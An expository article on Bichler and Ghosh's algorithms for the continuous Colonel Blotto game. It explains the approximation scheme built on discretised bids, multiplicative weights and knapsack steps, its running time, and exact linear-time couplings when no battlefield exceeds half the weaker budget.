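Reny's theorem permits such jumps under one condition. As the tiny amount shrinks to zero, the shares stay at 1 and 0, but the allocations approach a pair that is not an equilibrium. The theorem then requires one of the players to have a strategy that secures more than their limiting share, even if the opponent varies their strategy slightly. The stronger player cannot get more than 1, and the weaker player cannot secure more than 0, because a slight change lets the stronger player bid more than 1/3 on both battlefields. The condition therefore fails,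 and so do Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions. The game still has an equilibrium, since the stronger player can bid 1/2 on each battlefield, but these theorems do not prove that it exists.

In Bichler and Ghosh's direct proof, the stronger player blurs every allocation by shifting tiny random amounts between battlefields, keeping the total unchanged. A positive bid that would have tied now wins about half the time, which is worth the same as a tie, and a bid of 0 that would have tied now wins. Blurring therefore barely lowers the stronger player's payoff, if at all, and it makes ties so unlikely that the weaker player's payoff no longer jumps. A minimax theorem due to Hellmuth Kneser and Ky Fan, which needs this kind of continuity for only one player, then shows that the game has a value. The proof applies when b is below 1, and the older exact solutions cover equal budgets.

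### From infinitely many bids to a finite list

We consider one player at a time and call the other the opponent. Both have infinitely many possible allocations, so the algorithm needs finite lists that omit nothing important.

Suppose the player uses only finitely many different bids on each battlefield. The outcome of the opponent's reply then depends only on which of these bids, or 0, it ties or just exceeds on each battlefield. A combination of bids to tie or exceed fits the opponent's budget exactly when those bids add up to at most the budget, or to strictly less if any are to be exceeded. Any remainder, however small, can be split among the tiny increases. In the grid example, the weaker player wants to exceed 99 and 100, which add up to 199 and leave 1 to spare. One allocation for each combination that fits the budget is therefore enough to represent every reply in the continuous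 game.

This works only if finitely many bids are enough. To show that they are, Bichler and Ghosh imagine a nearly optimal strategy and divide its bids on each battlefield, from lowest to highest, into K groups of equal probability. They then round every bid down to the bottom of its group, which keeps the player within budget. Rounding raises the probability that the player bids at or below any given amount by at most 1/K, so the opponent's best share also rises by at most 1/K. About 1/ε bids per battlefield are therefore enough for an error of order ε.

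For example, each bid in Borel's disk solution is uniform on [0, 2/3], so dividing the bids into ten groups leaves only 0, 1/15, 2/15, ..., 9/15. The earlier draw of 0.129, 0.287 and 0.584 becomes 0.067, 0.267 and 0.533. An opponent with an equal budget can exceed all three bids at once when they add up to at most 14/15, and can then win up to 17/30 (about 0.567) of the total value on average. This is more than the 0.5 possible against the original strategy but within the limit of 0.6.

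The groups have equal probability rather than equal width because small changes in a bid can matter a lot. If a player bids just above 0.2 half the time, rounding those bids down to 0.2 lets the opponent often tie or win with bids that would have lost. Grouping by probability keeps this loss small for any strategy.

The rounded bids still come from an unknown strategy, and some may be irrational. But all that matters is the order of the bids on each battlefield and whether each sum of one bid per battlefield is below, equal to or above each player's budget. A bid of 1/π, about 0.318, could become 1/3 if this leaves all those comparisons unchanged. The comparisons are linear equations and inequalities with very simple coefficients. Since the original bids satisfy them, so do some fractions with denominators below a known bound. The algorithm can therefore use all fractions with denominators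 up to that bound as candidate bids, without any information about the optimal strategy.

The number of candidate bids is astronomical, but it has a manageable number of digits. The algorithm never writes out the list.

### Learning within the budget

The result is a finite game in which the player chooses among candidate allocations and the opponent chooses among representative replies. Bichler and Ghosh solve it approximately with the multiplicative weights method, which Beaglehole and colleagues had used for the version with whole soldiers. The earlier algorithm assigned weights to whole allocations, but this one assigns them to the bids on each battlefield, so the players in effect learn marginals.

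Marginals alone would soon drift out of reach. High bids win more often, and nothing in the marginals themselves makes a high bid on one battlefield reduce what is left for the others. The algorithm therefore selects a real allocation for each side in every round, and penalises marginals that differ from the selected allocations. Each round works like this:

1. For each side, the algorithm selects an allocation that fits the budget and has nearly the smallest penalty under the current penalty weights.
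2. It gives more weight to bids that do well against the other side's marginals after subtracting the penalty, and less weight to the others.
3. It increases the penalty weights wherever the marginals and the selected allocations disagree most.

The penalties compare probabilities at particular bid levels. If a player's marginal gives a 40% chance of bidding at most 0.2 on battlefield 1, then about 40% of the selected allocations should have a bid of at most 0.2 there. A long list of allocations can match this, but a single allocation can't, because the share would be either 0% or 100%.

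Step 1 is a knapsack problem, which means choosing items to maximise their total worth without exceeding a limit on total cost. Here the items are bids, one for each battlefield. A dynamic program solves the problem approximately. It rounds the worth of each combination to keep its table small, but adds up the costs exactly, so rounding can never push an allocation over budget.

After the last round, the algorithm discards the marginals and keeps the list of allocations it selected for the player. The player's strategy is to draw one of these allocations at random. The penalties keep the marginals of this strategy close to the average marginals during learning, so little of what the player learned is lost.

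The opponent's marginals also need penalties. The nearly optimal strategy from the previous step limits what an opponent can earn within the budget, but gives no guarantee against an opponent who overspends. Without penalties, the opponent's marginals could represent overspending, and the comparison with the nearly optimal strategy would fail.

The number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate bids, as is usual for this method. The algorithm divides the bids into ranges and updates each range as a unit to avoid updating every bid separately. It then repeats the whole calculation with the players' roles reversed.

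### Fewer battlefields and shorter numbers

Two preliminary steps make the calculation faster. The first reduces the number of small battlefields. For ε = 1/64, a battlefield is small if it is worth at most 1/640 of the total value. If there are more than 512 small battlefields, the algorithm replaces them with 512 that split their combined value equally. Fewer than 640 battlefields can be worth more than 1/640 of the total, so even a game with 100,000 battlefields shrinks to fewer than 1,152.

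The player still has to bid on the original battlefields. The simplest method is to pick a random representative for each small battlefield and copy its bid, scaled to the battlefield's value. Suppose six small battlefields of equal value have four representatives, with bids of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The scaled copies are two thirds as large. If the player happened to copy the highest bid for all six battlefields, the bids would total 1.2, twice the 0.6 available for them.

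Bichler and Ghosh coordinate the copies with a circle. The four representatives each occupy a quarter of it, in increasing order of their bids. The six battlefields each occupy a sixth of the same circle, and a random spin sets where these sixths begin. Each battlefield copies the lowest bid that its arc touches. If the spin is zero, the six bids are 0, 0, 0.067, 0.133, 0.133 and 0.2, for a total of 0.533. The total cannot exceed the representatives' 0.6, because no battlefield receives more than its arc's share of the bids it touches. Only the arcs that cross a boundary between quarters receive less than that share, and these arcs are short when the battlefields are small.

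The other preliminary step handles budgets with many digits. The algorithm replaces b with a nearby fraction that has fewer digits, finds strategies for that game and transfers them back to the original game. This needs care because a tiny change in b can have a large effect, as the jumps in the two-battlefield shares show.

Bichler and Ghosh prove that the changes that could spoil the transfer happen only at fractions whose denominators are below a known bound. They choose the substitute for b so that no such fraction lies between it and b. The algorithm can then adjust the amounts of one player's bids so that the opponent's slightly larger budget makes no important new combination of wins possible. The adjustment does not change which bids appear together in each allocation.

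### The running time

Let k be the smaller of n and 1/ε. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the strategies grows as

n + k²/ε⁵.

In bit operations, the bound is L + k³/ε⁶, where L is the number of bits in the input. So for a fixed accuracy, the running time is nearly proportional to the length of the input. Once the strategies are computed, drawing an allocation takes about n steps.

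High accuracy takes a lot of computation. In games with many battlefields, k equals 1/ε, so halving ε multiplies the second term of the arithmetic bound by 128. For ε = 0.01, that term is already 10^14. The bound also leaves out enormous constants. With the values used in the proof, learning takes more than 10^20 rounds even for two battlefields and ε = 0.5. Smaller constants might work in practice, but as written the algorithm is far too slow to use. The result settles how the difficulty of the problem grows, much as the first polynomial-time algorithm for whole soldiers did in 2016.

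Bichler and Ghosh used ChatGPT to optimise the algorithm and improve its running-time bounds, including the nearly linear dependence on input length. They also used it to help work out proof details from their own sketches and draft parts of the paper. Finally, they used it to write a version of the algorithm in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with formal proofs that the strategies respect the budgets and meet the equilibrium guarantees.

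### Exact equilibria in linear time

The paper's second algorithm is much faster and finds an exact equilibrium, but it works only if no battlefield is worth more than b/2. Under that condition, the Lotto marginals have valid couplings. Perchet and colleagues had reduced the problem to coupling at most four random bids, and they computed that coupling numerically. Bichler and Ghosh found explicit formulas for the coupling and a faster way to reduce the problem to it.

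In the earlier example, the battlefields are worth 0.25, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and b = 0.6. The weaker player has to contest each battlefield with probability 0.6, bidding uniformly between zero and twice the battlefield's value when it does. The algorithm chooses which battlefields to contest by considering two at a time. For the first two, it tosses a coin to decide which one the player contests for certain, and lowers the other's probability to 0.2. Each still has an average probability of 0.6, and the expected spending is unchanged.

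After three more such steps, the player might contest battlefields 1, 3 and 5 for certain, leave battlefield 2 empty, and contest battlefield 4 with probability 1/4. The algorithm then merges battlefields 3 and 5 into a group whose bid is uniform on [0, 0.6]. This leaves three bids to couple: the bid on battlefield 1, which is uniform on [0, 0.5], the group's bid, and the bid on battlefield 4, which is 0 with probability 3/4 and otherwise uniform on [0, 0.4].

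Every way to divide 0.6 among three bids is a point in a triangle, as in Borel's solution. Bichler and Ghosh place the probability on a few line segments instead of spreading it over an area. Three segments are enough in this example. Each entry in the table lists the bid on battlefield 1, the group's bid and the bid on battlefield 4.

| Probability | One end of the segment | Other end |
|---|---|---|
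| 75% | 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.6, 0 |
| 15% | 0.2, 0, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.1, 0 |
| 10% | 0.2, 0, 0.4 | 0, 0.6, 0 |

The player picks a segment with the given probability and then a uniformly random point on it. The bids at each point add up to 0.6. On the first segment, the bid on battlefield 1 is uniform from 0 to 0.5. The second segment covers the part of that range above 0.2 and the third covers the part below, both with the same density, so the bid is uniform overall. The other two bids also have the right distributions. At the midpoint of the first segment, the player bids 0.25 on battlefield 1 and 0.35 on the group, splitting the 0.35 into 0.233 for battlefield 3 and 0.117 for battlefield 5.

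If four bids remain instead of three, the algorithm usually splits them into two pairs and adds a helper bid to each, Z to one and d − Z to the other, for a suitable constant d. It couples each set of three so that its total is fixed, then drops the helpers. Because the helpers always add up to d, the four original bids also have a fixed total. This can fail if the uncertain bid is usually 0 but occasionally large. The algorithm then first decides whether this bid is 0 and adjusts the distributions of the other three accordingly.

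On the idealised machine that handles real numbers in one step, each draw takes time proportional to n. No algorithm can do better in general, since writing down n bids takes this long. An ordinary computer can use fractions instead and get within any ε of an equilibrium while spending the budget exactly. Its running time grows with the number of digits of accuracy, so halving ε adds only a little work. The FPTAS has no such guarantee for games outside the condition.

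Linear-time samplers already existed for some games with more than two players. Boix-Adserà and colleagues solved the game for three players with equal budgets whenever no battlefield is worth more than a third of the total. With three equal battlefields, each player picks a random point on a sphere of radius 1 and bids the squares of its three coordinates, which add up to 1. By Archimedes' result, each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, so a bid is at most x with probability √x. A bid of x therefore beats both opponents with probability x, so every allocation that spends the whole budget earns a third of the total value on average.

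Bichler and Ghosh's exact method also works for two players with player-specific values. Perchet and colleagues had shown how to find every pair of prices that gives a Lotto equilibrium, by sorting the battlefields by the ratio of the players' values and solving a series of cubic equations. There is always at least one such pair and never more than 3n + 3. Bichler and Ghosh's method checks whether any pair keeps every range of bids within the smaller budget. If one does, the same couplings turn its Lotto equilibrium into an exact equilibrium of the Blotto game. If none does, the Blotto game may have other equilibria, but neither this method nor the FPTAS, which requires common values, is guaranteed to find one.

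### Limits of the approximation

Like the algorithms for whole soldiers, the FPTAS solves one game at a time and gives no general formula. The strategies it computes give each player an expected share within ε of their equilibrium share. No general method is known yet for finding an exact equilibrium outside the cases already solved.

The error is a fraction of the total value, so it can exceed the weaker player's entire equilibrium share when that share is small. With five equal battlefields and b = 0.22, the share is 0.04. If ε is 0.05, the weaker player could bid nothing and still be part of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

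Approximately optimal strategies can also be quite different from exact ones. Suppose a battlefield is worth 0.005 of the total, and the weaker player contests it 60% of the time in an exact equilibrium. If that player always leaves it empty and otherwise plays the same strategy, the opponent can gain at most 0.005. The changed strategy and the opponent's original one still form a 0.005-Nash equilibrium, but anyone who used them to predict how often the weaker player contests the battlefield would get 0% instead of 60%.
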